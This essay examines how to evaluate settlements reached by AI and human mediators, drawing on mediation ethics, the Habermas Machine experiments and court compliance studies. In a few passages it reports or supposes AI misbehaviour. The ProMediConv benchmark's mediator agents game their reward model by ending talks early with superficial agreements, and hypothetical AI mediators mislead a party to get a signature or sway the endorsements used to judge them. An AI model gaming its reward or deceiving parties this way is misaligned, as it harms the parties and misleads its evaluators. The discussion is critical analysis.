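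Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what an informed self could reasonably want a person to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to that person. This suggests that a mediator should ask what Ben would approve after hearing things that somebody could actually tell him.

A similar dispute arises over "nudges", which steer people by changing how choices are presented without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden replied that this test assumes people have settled preferences underneath their mistakes, which they may often lack. If Ben values the name at 25 when he fills in a list and at 5 after some thought, a third way of asking might produce 12, and perhaps no fact about Ben makes any of these numbers right.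 Sugden would rather judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to make exchanges they want, which would put much more weight on the signature.

Sunstein conceded part of this in 2018. He thought the test worked where people had a clear aim beforehand or would admit to a lapse of self-control. He accepted that it gave no single answer where people would be content with several outcomes or where the nudge itself had formed their preferences.

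Sugden is probably right about some disputes, but Ben has a reason for his new number that Ana could check, and he would presumably give the same reason next week. If his verdict changed with the wording of the question, an evaluator should record that he has no considered verdict rather than use his last answer.

### Consent in mediation

Mediators came to a similar standard through their professional ethics. The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted jointly. Its first standard is self-determination, which means that each party decides voluntarily and makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. McKnight (2018) points out in *The Importance of Self-Determination* that the principle covers every stage, from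 choosing the mediator to withdrawing from the talks.

The 2005 text was still in circulation at a mediation summit in spring 2026. The separate code for family cases is newer. AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) describes how the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' drafters reworked that code, addressing self-determination and technology among other subjects.

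A "free and informed" choice requires more than a signature, but the general code gives mediators only modest duties to bring one about. Under the code, mediators can't personally guarantee that a choice is informed, but they should, where appropriate, tell parties about the importance of consulting other professionals. The American Bar Association has since issued Opinion 518, on misleading statements by lawyers who mediate. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, parties reasonably expect a frank assessment from a neutral, so a mediator may not use the puffery that the rules allow an advocate. An AI mediator that told Ben the café's name was a valuable brand, just to get him to sign, would fail this standard even if he was happy with the settlement.

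Nolan-Haley (1999), in *Informed Consent in Mediation*, wanted informed consent to guide the whole practice of mediation. She argued that how much protection a party needs depends on where the mediation takes place, whether the party chose to be there, and whether they have a lawyer. A party who is there by court order and has no lawyer needs the most. By that reasoning, many users of a cheap online mediator would need a good deal of protection, because they are unlikely to pay for a lawyer in a dispute over a few thousand dollars.

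Welsh (2001) made the most concrete proposal, in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*. Early advocates of mediation expected the parties to do the talking, choose the norms that mattered, invent the options and decide whether to settle. As courts adopted mediation, lawyers took over most of this and left the parties to choose among the options presented to them. Some mediators also began pressing their own view of the case to get a settlement, which practitioners call muscle mediation.

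Parties who complained afterwards rarely succeeded. In one case that Welsh describes, a woman said her mediation had run from 9 a.m. until 1 a.m. the next day, that she had been hungry and in considerable pain, and that she had neither read nor understood the agreement. The court held that even if all this were true, it wouldn't amount to excessive pressure.

Welsh considered making such claims easier to prove, but thought that doing so would lead to more lawsuits and force mediators to testify about confidential talks. She proposed instead that mediated settlements should become binding only after three days, and that parties should not be able to waive this cooling-off period. American law already had similar rules when she wrote. Buyers could cancel a doorstep sale within three days, and older workers had 21 days to consider giving up an age-discrimination claim and seven more to change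 their minds. Florida allowed ten days after a family mediation that the parties had attended without lawyers.

The obvious objection is that people will back out from ordinary remorse, so fewer cases will settle. Welsh answered that losing some settlements is acceptable if self-determination is the fundamental principle. She also expected mediators to change their behaviour, since they have less reason to bully a party who can cancel the settlement a few days later. She would have allowed exceptions for cases about to go to trial, and perhaps for experienced businesspeople who want to be bound at once.

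She had only anecdotal evidence on cancellations. In Florida, very few parties seemed to cancel within their ten days. The rest may have approved of their settlements, but they may also have forgotten that they could cancel or been unable to face starting again, so a party's not cancelling during a cooling-off period is weak evidence of endorsement.

A cooling-off period also wouldn't have helped Ben. It would have given him time but no new information, and he could only have kept the deal or cancelled it. Even by his second list, the deal is worth 65 to him and cancelling is worth 40, so he would keep it. To correct his mistake, he would also need a chance to propose changes, as in Raiffa's post-settlement settlements. But if he could both cancel and propose changes, he could sign, learn what Ana was willing to give, and then threaten to cancel unless she gave more.

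The idea also appears in later work. Reilly (2023) says that court programmes should, among other things, tell parties about cooling-off periods. Welsh (2017), in *Do You Believe in Magic?*, suggested online tools that would inform people before a mediation and let them examine their own aims. An AI adviser could do this cheaply, and with one Ben might have found out about the joint statement before he signed anything.

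Some mediation scholars doubt that anyone fully achieves self-determination. *Are You in Favor of Self-Determination in Mediation?*, a response to Andrew Mamo's critique of the concept, calls self-determination an admirable but unattainable ideal and recommends aiming for "the best possible decision-making under the circumstances." This contrast is close to the one between idealised approval and reflective endorsement, and the recommendation favours reflective endorsement, the more practical of the two.

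### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an early AI mediator built by Google DeepMind, explicitly aimed for endorsement. It was designed to help small groups find common ground on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports tests with thousands of people in the United Kingdom.

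Participants, usually in groups of five, each spent five minutes writing a private opinion. One language model then drafted 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose one. It repeated the procedure to produce several statements, which the participants ranked themselves. They then wrote private critiques of the winning statement, and the system used these to produce revised versions. One question took about 15 minutes, and participants never spoke to each other.

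The researchers had trained the second model on earlier participants' rankings. In effect, the system searched for wording it predicted people would endorse, and the researchers then checked the prediction by asking them.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write the group's statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they had no round of critiques to work with. The machine's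 result is respectable, but it doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it more just because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used only some of them. People still preferred the statements that had used their critiques. In divided groups, where minorities made up 29% of members on average, the revisions also raised the weight of minority opinions from 0.29 to 0.36.

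People's own views also moved, and groups became less evenly split. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said afterward that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own written opinion did.

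That last figure is closer to a measure of satisfaction on the day than of reflective endorsement. Participants gave their verdicts minutes after reading the statements. The system did no fact-checking, and participants heard no expert testimony, even in the virtual citizens' assembly, where 200 demographically representative people met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Participants also gave nothing up by agreeing. Endorsing a well-written paragraph about the retirement age is much easier than handing over a café lease, so results about the statements may not carry over to settlements.

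Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose work inspired the name, was unhappy with it. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) cites a German newspaper's report that he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory, and that DeepMind said it did not intend to use his name again.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes two criticisms that matter for mediation. The first is that the machine takes people's preferences as given and tries to satisfy them, when deliberation should also help people form them. Participants did change their minds, which partly answers this criticism, but they did so by reading drafts, without having to defend a view to anyone who disagreed. The second is that the machine can't finish without an agreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a disagreement, and that people may endorse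 it as the outcome of a fair process. That works for an opinion about prisons, but Ana and Ben can't divide a café by recording that they disagree. A mediator that must always produce something for them to endorse will sometimes push them into a deal they should refuse.

The system also gives every participant's ranking equal weight. In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that this ignores how much each person has at stake. Comparing those stakes raises the same difficulty as comparing Ana's points with Ben's.

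The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) concedes that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. Its suggestion to show people the machine's predictions about them and let them correct the mistakes is promising. If an AI mediator had shown Ben its prediction that he would care a lot about owning the name, he might have noticed the error a week earlier. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the critics, that endorsement isn't enough unless people can trace and contest how a system has represented them.

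Another line of work is less encouraging for this standard. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate for people, so that they don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. This would save a lot of time, but participants find out what they think by reading and rewriting. Someone whose representative does this for them hasn't reflected on the issue unless they go through the result carefully afterwards.

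Some people won't take part if an AI is mediating. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. The people who rate an AI mediator are therefore likely to be the ones who didn't mind using one.

### When to ask, what to show and whose answer counts

Sobel's worry about conflicting points of view becomes a practical problem when someone has to choose when to ask Ben whether he endorses the deal. He may dislike it after a week, accept it after a month and regret it again in five years. No date is uniquely correct, but some are clearly bad. On the evening of the signing, he is tired and has had no time to think. After five years, he knows how everything turned out and may blame the settlement for the effects of a recession.

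A sensible evaluator would decide in advance when to question Ben, choosing a date late enough for him to have thought about the deal but early enough that luck hasn't largely determined how it turned out. The evaluator would ask whether he would make the same choice given what he could have known at the time. Asking twice is better, because an answer that stays the same from one month to the next deserves more trust. Asking before the deal binds him is better still, because his answer can then change something. The sociologist Craig McEwen and the political scientist Richard Maiman thought parties showed real consent by being willing to reject tentative deals.

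The choice of information is harder, because whoever chooses it can influence the answer. Ben will probably approve if he hears only about the legal costs he has avoided, but probably not if he hears only what a similar café sold for last year. He can't be told everything, and trying to do so would bury the few facts that matter. A fair procedure would let Ben and Ana each add facts and ask for more, and would give both of them access to someone with no stake in the deal. An AI mediator that has just proposed the settlement is a poor choice for that job, because it could influence the verdict people use to judge it.

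The alternatives must also be limited to deals that Ana would have accepted. Otherwise Ben could compare the deal with one in which he gets the lease, the name and all the cash, and he would regret almost anything he signed. The deal with the joint statement qualifies because Ana prefers it too.

This also helps when the two verdicts differ. Suppose Ana endorses the signed deal and Ben doesn't. The evaluator should first look for a change that Ben wants and Ana would accept, and shouldn't average their answers, because her approval doesn't make the deal any better for him. The café example has such a change, so the mediator missed something, and Ben's verdict is evidence of that. Ana might also withdraw her endorsement once she sees that she could have had 70 instead of 60.

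But Ben might instead have decided that he should have been paid something for the lease. Ana would have to pay all of it, and she refuses. The settlement then lacks Ben's endorsement, and an honest record should include that, but it doesn't show that the mediator did badly, because there may have been no deal that both would endorse. Counting a settlement as a success only if both parties endorse it would also reward whoever is harder to please, because an AI mediator trained to win both endorsements would learn to favour the party more likely to complain.

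An adviser or delegate works for one side, so the client's verdict comes first. If Ben had sent a delegate that got him the cash, the name and the statement by lying to Ana about the café's debts, he might sincerely endorse the result, at least until she found out. Her refusal to endorse it would then be the only sign in either verdict that something had gone wrong.

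## The case for judging by durability

If Ben's delegate lied about the café's debts, the lie would probably also affect what Ana does next. Once the creditors write to her, she may stop handing over the cash and call a lawyer, which would show that she didn't endorse the deal without anyone having to ask her. People who judge by durability think the parties' actions over the following months are better evidence than anything they say or score on the day they settle.

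Their main reason is that keeping to a settlement takes more commitment than approving of it. Ben can sign a settlement or praise it in a minute, but someone who has made nine of twelve monthly payments has parted with money nine times. Scores are also easier to inflate than a record of who paid whom over the following year would be. *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for AI mediators in legal disputes, describes a failure it calls short-cut resolution, in which mediator agents exploited the model that rewarded them by ending the conversation early with a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed. Finishing in fewer turns also improved their results on another measure.

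Most people go to a mediator to end a dispute. If both parties would endorse the terms but neither carries them out, the dispute isn't over.

### What counts as lasting

Follow-up studies measure durability in several ways. Compliance is whether each party did what the settlement required. Return to court is whether anyone filed anything further about the dispute within a set period, usually a year. New problems are any further trouble between the same people, whether or not the settlement covered it. Some studies also ask about the state of the relationship. A settlement can do well on one measure and badly on another. Ana and Ben might both comply fully and never speak again, or they might fall out over the café's old website while every payment arrives on time.

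Answers about compliance depend on whom one asks. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter followed up small claims cases in Maryland after mediation or trial. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their own follow-through at 4.66 on average and the other side's at 3.66. Compliance can also be grudging. In experiments published in 2020, Einav Hart and Maurice Schweitzer found that haggling over terms can make people perform worse afterwards than if they had never negotiated. This matters a lot if Ana has promised to help Ben with the handover, but little if all she owes is a cheque.

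Court records avoid the problem of self-flattering answers, but they only show who returned to court. If a tenant didn't return, the records don't show whether the tenant was paid or gave up on being paid. Charkoudian and colleagues counted appeals and motions to reopen a case along with requests for enforcement, so a return to court in their data doesn't always mean someone broke an agreement.

### Small claims in Maine

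The most striking evidence for mediation comes from *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (McEwen and Maiman, 1984), a study of contested cases in six Maine courts where people could sue for up to $800. The mediation programme grew out of an experiment in which humanities academics volunteered as mediators after learning the basics. Most sessions lasted 20 to 40 minutes. The researchers interviewed litigants four to eight weeks after the hearing. If the defendant hadn't yet paid in full, they telephoned again six to 18 months after the case.

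In 316 cases the defendant ended up owing something, nearly always money. This is how many had complied by the follow-up:

| How the case ended | Cases | In full | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated settlement | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Settlement the parties negotiated alone | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judgment after mediation failed | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
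| Judgment without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

These figures rest mostly on plaintiffs' answers, but where both sides answered, their accounts matched 91% of the time.

The courts didn't assign cases at random, so the people who mediated may have been more willing to pay from the start. McEwen and Maiman replied that litigants had less choice than this suggests. In 41% of the cases the parties had no say in how the court would handle their dispute, or thought they had none. Sometimes no mediator was free, and some judges sent every contested case to mediation. Defendants whom the court had sent to mediation complied in full almost as often (78.0%) as those who had chosen it (82.2%).

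The researchers also used a statistical model to control for the amount owed, the defendant's income, whether the defendant was a business, and other features of the case. For an average case, settlements by consent, mediated or not, were still about 11 percentage points more likely than judgments to produce at least some payment. Among defendants who paid something, however, consent made no significant difference to whether they paid in full.

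Another kind of selection is harder to rule out. The first row of the table includes only successful mediations, and people who can agree on terms may also be more likely to keep their word. When failed mediations are included, 114 of the 150 mediated defendants (76%) complied in full, compared with 44.5% of those who went straight to a judgment. Businesses pay more reliably than individuals and made up more of the mediated cases, but among individuals alone the rates were still 68% and 36%. Without random assignment, this can't prove that mediation caused the difference, but a tendency for cooperative people to settle doesn't explain it.

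The 29 cases that the parties settled by themselves suggest that consent is not enough. These defendants had also agreed to their terms, yet fewer than half paid in full, about the same rate as defendants whom a judge had ordered to pay. Consent alone may have got them to start paying, since 86% paid something, compared with 65% of defendants under a judgment without mediation. The group is small, and its true rate of full compliance could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. It also contained only four businesses, but even among individuals, 73% complied in full with mediated settlements and only 40% with settlements they had negotiated alone.

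The terms partly explain this. Mediated settlements averaged 55% of what the plaintiff had claimed, compared with 77% for settlements the parties negotiated alone and 80% for judgments. In about a third of settlements, mediated or not, the defendant agreed to pay on the spot or the same day, and 98% of those defendants paid in full. In 14 cases the plaintiff also had to do something, such as repair a faulty swimming pool before collecting the money for it, and all 14 defendants complied.

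These terms are sensible, but they show how someone could fake durability after all. A mediator who wanted a perfect compliance record could press every claimant to take a small sum in cash. A claimant who collects all of a $300 settlement would then count as a success, although she ends up with less than one who collects half of an $800 judgment.

### Did other courts find the same?

Wissler looked for the same effect in four courts around Boston and barely found it (*Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, 1995). Defendants complied in full with 62% of mediated settlements, 60% of judgments without mediation, and 71% of judgments after failed mediation.

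Only 36% of the people who had gone straight to trial in two of the courts gave an interview, and only 16% in the other two. If defendants who had paid were keener to talk, the trial figure would be too high. Wissler thought that plaintiffs who hadn't been paid would be just as keen, because they wanted to complain. Timing can't account for the disagreement. The interviews took place after 6 to 12 weeks, much earlier than Maine's final follow-up, but the gap in Maine was already 73% to 35% at the first interview.

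In both studies, defendants were more likely to pay when they owed less. In Maine, they were also more likely to pay something if they thought the outcome was fair, but in Boston compliance had no significant relationship with defendants' satisfaction with the outcome or how fair they thought it was. Whether plaintiffs in Boston felt the dispute was really settled had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of the money they had received.

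The wider evidence is closer to the Maine findings than to the Boston findings, with some exceptions. *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2004) reviewed eight studies of compliance in small claims mediation. Full compliance ranged from 62% to 90%, typically one to six months after the session, and most of the studies with a comparison group found better compliance than after trial. But in the two studies that measured this, people who had mediated were no more likely than people who had gone to trial to think the dispute was really settled. One of those studies also measured later problems with the other party and found no difference. Mediation may therefore do more to get debts paid than to end the conflict between the parties.

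In larger civil cases, compliance with mediated settlements was generally 90% or more. One study of these cases found that parties complied equally well with mediated and unmediated settlements. It is therefore risky to conclude from Maine's 29 cases that parties comply reliably only when a mediator helped them settle. Lawyers were usually involved in the larger cases, and they may provide some of the help that a mediator gives two people arguing in a courthouse corridor.

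Few researchers have studied how settlements hold up over time. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* pooled the results of earlier studies and found 20 estimates of mediation's effect on settlement rates, five on perceived compliance, and one on long-term satisfaction. Only one of the five compliance estimates came from a study with random assignment. The average effect on compliance was positive but small.

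The Maryland study is one of the better recent ones because Charkoudian and colleagues drew their comparison cases from the same courts on days when no mediator or settlement attorney was present, which removes most of the litigants' choice about whether to mediate. After adjusting for the type of case and the parties' circumstances, they estimated that 21% of cases settled with a mediator's or settlement attorney's help would return to court within a year, compared with 42% of all other cases.

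This comparison has the weakness that the failed mediations helped to fix in Maine. The 42% includes people who tried mediation and couldn't agree. Settlements that the parties reached alone had no significant effect on returns to court, but there were only about 15, too few to tell whether such settlements make a difference. The first weakness affects the results for relationships less. A few months later, people who had been through mediation or a settlement conference, whether or not they had settled, reported a better relationship with the other party than people who had gone to trial. However, the researchers reached only 166 of the 402 people they tried to call.

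A related study covered minor criminal cases between people with an ongoing relationship. The Maryland Judiciary reports that mediated cases were almost five times less likely to return to criminal court within 12 months, but that mediation made no significant difference to whether the same people ended up in civil court. An evaluator would need to check both courts to see the full result. The mediator's approach also seems to matter, since other research for the Maryland Judiciary found more returns to court where mediators spent a larger share of the time meeting privately with each side.

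### Good agreements that did not last

The studies so far mostly measure whether people paid. In *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, Pruitt and colleagues (1993) examined what makes a settlement last when people must keep dealing with each other. They recorded and analysed 73 sessions at a community mediation centre in Buffalo, New York, 63 of which ended in agreement. They interviewed the participants straight afterwards and again four to eight months later.

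According to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, an organisation that collects research on court mediation, 59% of complainants and 62% of respondents reported at follow-up that the other party had complied. About three-quarters reported no new problems. Equal numbers described the relationship as pleasant and unpleasant, so a good number were keeping to an agreement while still on bad terms with the other party.

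Pruitt and colleagues rated how far each agreement solved the parties' immediate problems, and found no relationship between that rating and later compliance, better relations or the absence of new problems. What happened in the session was a better predictor. When the two sides worked on the problem together, complainants later saw more improvement in the relationship. When the respondent, the person complained about, felt that the mediation was fair and had brought out all the problems, the complainant later reported more success on every long-term measure.

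This result is evidence against the idea that a high score on stated interests will make a settlement last. Ben's missing joint statement is a small example of a problem that didn't come out. The respondent's part in the result also makes sense, because a complaint about noise or insults usually ends with the respondent promising to behave differently, and such a promise is hard to keep to people who never heard your side.

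But the study may have missed a modest effect of agreement quality, because with at most 63 agreements, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 wouldn't have been statistically significant. Also, nobody assigned respondents to fair or unfair sessions, so those who came in ready to make peace may have found the session fair and also behaved well afterwards.

Divorce settlements have to last much longer, often until the children grow up. *Does Mediation Work?* (Meierding, 1993) surveyed couples who had used a private mediation centre in Ventura, California. Almost 90% of the cases in which the couple had agreed on every issue involved no further court action, and satisfaction didn't fade over time. But couples who choose private mediation and then settle everything are probably the ones most likely to stay out of court anyway.

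### When somebody else holds the deal together

Researchers on war have studied whether settlements last because of their terms or because of outside pressure. In *Agreement without Peace?*, Beardsley (2008) examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and argued that mediation helps governments find terms they can accept in the short run, but can also give them artificial reasons to sign. When the mediator's influence fades and the two sides' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached without a mediator. Werner and Yuen (2005) had similarly found that ceasefires were more likely to collapse when third parties had pressed the combatants to accept them.

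The size of these effects is still in dispute. Two researchers reanalysed Beardsley's work on mediators who use threats and rewards. In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) then accepted that gentler mediation did less for lasting peace than he had first estimated, but he rejected some of their other conclusions.

Barbara Walter's *Committing to Peace* reports that, in the civil wars she studied, combatants who negotiated almost always went back to fighting unless a third party stepped in to enforce or verify the transition. With that help, settlements almost always succeeded, whatever the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity. Walter argues that acceptable terms aren't enough, because each side also needs a credible guarantee that the other won't take advantage of it once it disarms.

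Walter's and Beardsley's findings are compatible if a settlement's durability depends on how long the outsider stays involved. Suppose the café's bank tells Ana and Ben that it will call in their loan unless they sign by Friday. If the bank then loses interest, the deal may fall apart, because the threat was the only reason they accepted it. If the bank watches them for the next three years, the deal may hold because the threat remains. In both cases, how long the deal lasts is weak evidence about its terms.

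Most civil settlements are somewhere in between, because a court backs them but does little to enforce them. McEwen and Maiman describe the small claims court's power to enforce payment as extremely limited, so the Maine defendants who paid mostly weren't being forced to. Their payments are therefore better evidence than compliance under close supervision would be.

### Bad deals that last and good deals that fail

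The tenant who underestimated her chances in court signed for $200, far less than she should have accepted. By almost any measure of durability, her settlement was perfect, because the landlord paid her in full the same afternoon, nobody went back to court, and she never had to deal with him again.

Some people in the Maine interviews accepted terms they thought were unfair. One plaintiff said, "By then I was worn down; I was tired of it." Another litigant had a plane to catch. Most defendants who thought the outcome was unfair still paid. Among those who had settled by consent, 75% of those who called the outcome unfair complied in full, compared with 83% of those who called it fair. An evaluator who knew only that a defendant had paid would have learned very little about whether he approved of the settlement.

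Compliance also depends on who the parties are. In Maine, 91% of large businesses, professionals and government agencies paid in full, compared with 73% of small businesses and landlords and 49% of individuals. An AI mediator for solvent companies would therefore have a better compliance record than one for flatmates, even if the second did its job better.

Evaluators can fix some of these problems. Wissler counted only payments that defendants made before the plaintiff took any further court action, which at least separates defendants who kept their promise from those who paid only after a fight. Evaluators can also compare mediators on similar cases with similar defendants, and check whether either party could realistically have walked away from the deal. If Ben left the settlement alone when he could have reopened it cheaply, that is some evidence that he endorses it, but not if he couldn't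 afford a lawyer.

A good settlement can fail or need revision because circumstances change. A defendant who agrees to pay $40 a month may lose his job in the fourth month. A custody schedule that suits a toddler won't suit a ten-year-old, and the parents may be right to go back to court to change it. If evaluators count every change as a failure, they will favour rigid agreements over ones that people can adapt. It would be fairer to record separately whether a party broke the terms, both parties agreed to change them, or events made them impossible to carry out.

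The length of the obligation also affects compliance. In the Maine settlements with instalments, only 31% of defendants had complied in full by the follow-up, against 98% where they had agreed to pay at once. Some instalments weren't due yet, and others depended, as McEwen and Maiman put it, on the defendant's goodwill, memory and solvency weeks or months later. Comparing what each party has done with what was due by the follow-up corrects for the instalments not yet due, but it doesn't remove the added risk of default. A claimant may sensibly accept that risk, preferring a possible $700 over two years to a certain $300 today.

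All this makes durability more useful for detecting bad settlements than for certifying good ones. If Ana stops paying in the second month and nothing in her life has changed, either the terms were wrong for her or she never meant to keep them, and both are reasons to call the settlement bad. If she is still paying after a year, she may be content, resigned or afraid of being sued, and somebody would have to ask her to find out which.

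### No long record for AI

No published study seems to have followed AI-brokered settlements for months afterwards, because the experiments end when the talks end. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), someone walked away in 47% of the 55 disputes with an AI mediator and 58% of the 50 with a human mediator. With so few disputes, that difference could easily be chance. Participants expressed less negative emotion after the AI's messages than before them, and in disputes with plenty of room for joint gains, pairs with the AI mediator earned more points in total. But the parties were settling for points and had nothing to carry out afterwards, so an experiment of this design can't measure compliance.

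Platforms that handle real disputes could measure durability. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) lists several that have used software to propose settlements, including SAMA in India, +Acordo in Brazil and Rechtwijzer in the Netherlands. A service that has both parties' contact details and a signed list of who owes what could check on every case six months later for almost nothing. Yet long follow-ups of online dispute resolution are hard to find. Adri's current version is less than a year old, so none of its settlements has a full year's record yet.

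## How human mediators find hollow agreements

Human mediators try to catch hollow agreements while the parties are still talking and can change the terms. Checking a platform's settlements after six months would show which ones had failed, but too late to help the people who signed them.

### Five faults in a valid deal

Every clause Ben signed was sensible, but the settlement was hollow because nobody had voiced his wish for a joint statement with Ana.

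Other deals contain terms that the parties can't carry out. Suppose the settlement promises Ben the café's cash by Friday, but the business has to keep most of it until the tax office works out the final bill, which takes two months. Ana and Ben both meant what they signed, but Ben won't get the money on time.

Sometimes a party consents out of fatigue or pressure. Suppose the talks have run from nine in the morning until ten at night, and Ana's babysitter has called twice. Ana drops her claim to any of the cash so she can go home, and by the next morning she is looking for a way out of the agreement.

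A deal can also depend on someone who wasn't at the mediation. Ana and Ben signed the lease together, so Ana needs the landlord's consent to hold it alone. Nobody has called him, and he would rather rent to a pharmacy. In other disputes, the missing person, such as a husband who lent the café money and expects it back, has no legal say but can still make the deal fail.

The two sides may also read the same words differently. The settlement gives Ben "the name". He thinks this means the sign comes down at once, while Ana assumes she can leave it up until it needs repainting. Reading the clause aloud wouldn't reveal the disagreement, because both of them accept the wording.

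One deal can have several of these faults, and a mediator watching for one will easily miss another. For example, a mediator who only asks Ana whether she feels pressured won't find the tax bill.

### What mediators do about them

Mediators have some standard checks, which they learn mostly from training courses and from each other.

In a caucus, the mediator meets Ben alone and promises not to repeat anything to Ana without his permission. She asks what he has avoided saying in front of Ana, and what might make him regret the deal. Ben might bring up the staff, because he can do it without asking Ana for a favour. He could also admit that he is only signing to get it over with. Before they go back, they agree on what the mediator may tell Ana.

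Reality testing means asking whether the proposed terms will work and what happens without them. Asking Ana how she would pay a lawyer for a year makes her more willing to sign, but asking which account Ben's money will come from, and whether the tax office has a claim on it, may make the deal fall apart. A mediator who badly wants a settlement therefore has a reason to dwell on Ana's legal fees and avoid asking about Ben's money.

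To check that the parties have agreed to the same thing, the mediator asks each of them to restate what they will do, by when, and what happens if they don't. She shouldn't summarise the deal for them, because if they nod, she learns only that they don't object to her wording. When Ben restates the deal himself and says "and the sign comes down on Friday", Ana will probably interrupt if she understood it differently.

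The mediator can then ask them about the first few weeks. Who has the keys on Monday? Who calls the landlord, and what if he says no? When does the money leave the account? What will the staff hear, and from whom? Together, these mundane questions would bring up the landlord, the tax bill and probably the sign. The question about the staff is also the most likely to make Ben think of the joint statement. But Ana will say yes to everything at ten at night, so none of the questions will help much with her.

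For her, the remedy is for the mediator to adjourn until the morning, or to tell both parties that they are free to leave without a deal. This is harder than it sounds, partly because an offer to stop can come across as a threat. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies for the American Bar Association. In one of them, on labour disputes, settlement was more likely when the mediator threatened to quit. Another listed late hours among labour mediators' tactics, so some mediators evidently see tired negotiators as an opportunity.

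### What researchers have tested

Wissler's review includes no measure of how often mediators detect hollow agreements, so we can't tell from this research whether they catch most of them or hardly any. The vast majority of the studies recorded whether the dispute settled, fewer than half asked the parties what they thought of the mediation or its outcome, and only a few looked at whether the settlement lasted. Most of these studies would therefore count it as a failure if a mediator noticed that Ana was exhausted and sent everybody home.

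One of the labour studies came fairly close to finding hollow agreements. Two months after the mediation, its researchers asked whether the agreement had left anything unclear, whether it was lasting, and whether it felt like the parties' own. Those are good questions for the purpose, but the researchers combined the answers with a measure of whether the dispute had settled at all, and reported a single score.

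Figures from nine Ohio courts suggest that even professionals close to a case can misjudge how a party feels about it. Parties and lawyers filled in questionnaires before they left the courthouse. According to Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, 78% of the parties who settled in mediation thought their settlement was at least somewhat fair, compared with 97% of the lawyers. A settlement that a party considers unfair isn't necessarily hollow, because the party may still prefer it to a trial.

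Wissler sorted mediators' actions into seven groups, such as pressing the parties, giving opinions, and drawing out the parties' own ideas. No group had consistent effects across the studies. For most combinations of action and outcome, at least as many studies found no effect as found one. Mediators are often much more confident about what works than these findings warrant. Wissler and Weiner (2017), in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?*, complain that claims about the best techniques often rest on "assumptions, anecdotal observations, and untested beliefs".

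#### Small claims in Maryland

*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) comes closest to testing the checks above. Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter later published the small claims research in a journal as *What works in alternative dispute resolution?* (2019). Observers sat in on 116 cases and coded what the mediators and the parties said and did. The researchers surveyed 269 participants, reached 114 of them again an average of about four months later, and searched the court records after a year.

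They found three sets of techniques that mediators tended to use together:

- Reflecting means saying back the feelings and interests that a party has expressed.
- Offering opinions and solutions is what it sounds like, and in some of the analyses it includes predictions about what a court would do.
- Eliciting means asking the parties for solutions, following up with questions about who, what, when and how, summarising what they have agreed, and asking whether that will take care of the situation.

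Eliciting therefore includes much of the restating and walking through that mediators recommend, although here the mediator does most of the restating.

Cases with more eliciting were more likely to end in agreement and less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. The result on agreements is partly circular, because the coders counted handing the parties a written agreement as part of eliciting, and a mediator can do that only if the parties have agreed. The result on returns to court is more useful, because the researchers controlled for whether the parties had reached an agreement.

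However, neither eliciting nor anything else the mediators did made people significantly more likely to say that they had become clearer about what they wanted and that the underlying issues had come out. This is the study's closest measure of whether a hidden interest surfaced. The evidence is split, because eliciting was associated with a higher score on a similar measure in a companion study of Maryland custody cases, which Wissler also reviewed. Having a mediator or settlement attorney at all does seem to help. In a larger Maryland comparison that the Resolution Systems Institute summarises, people who had been through such a session were more likely than people who had only been to court to say that all the underlying issues had come out.

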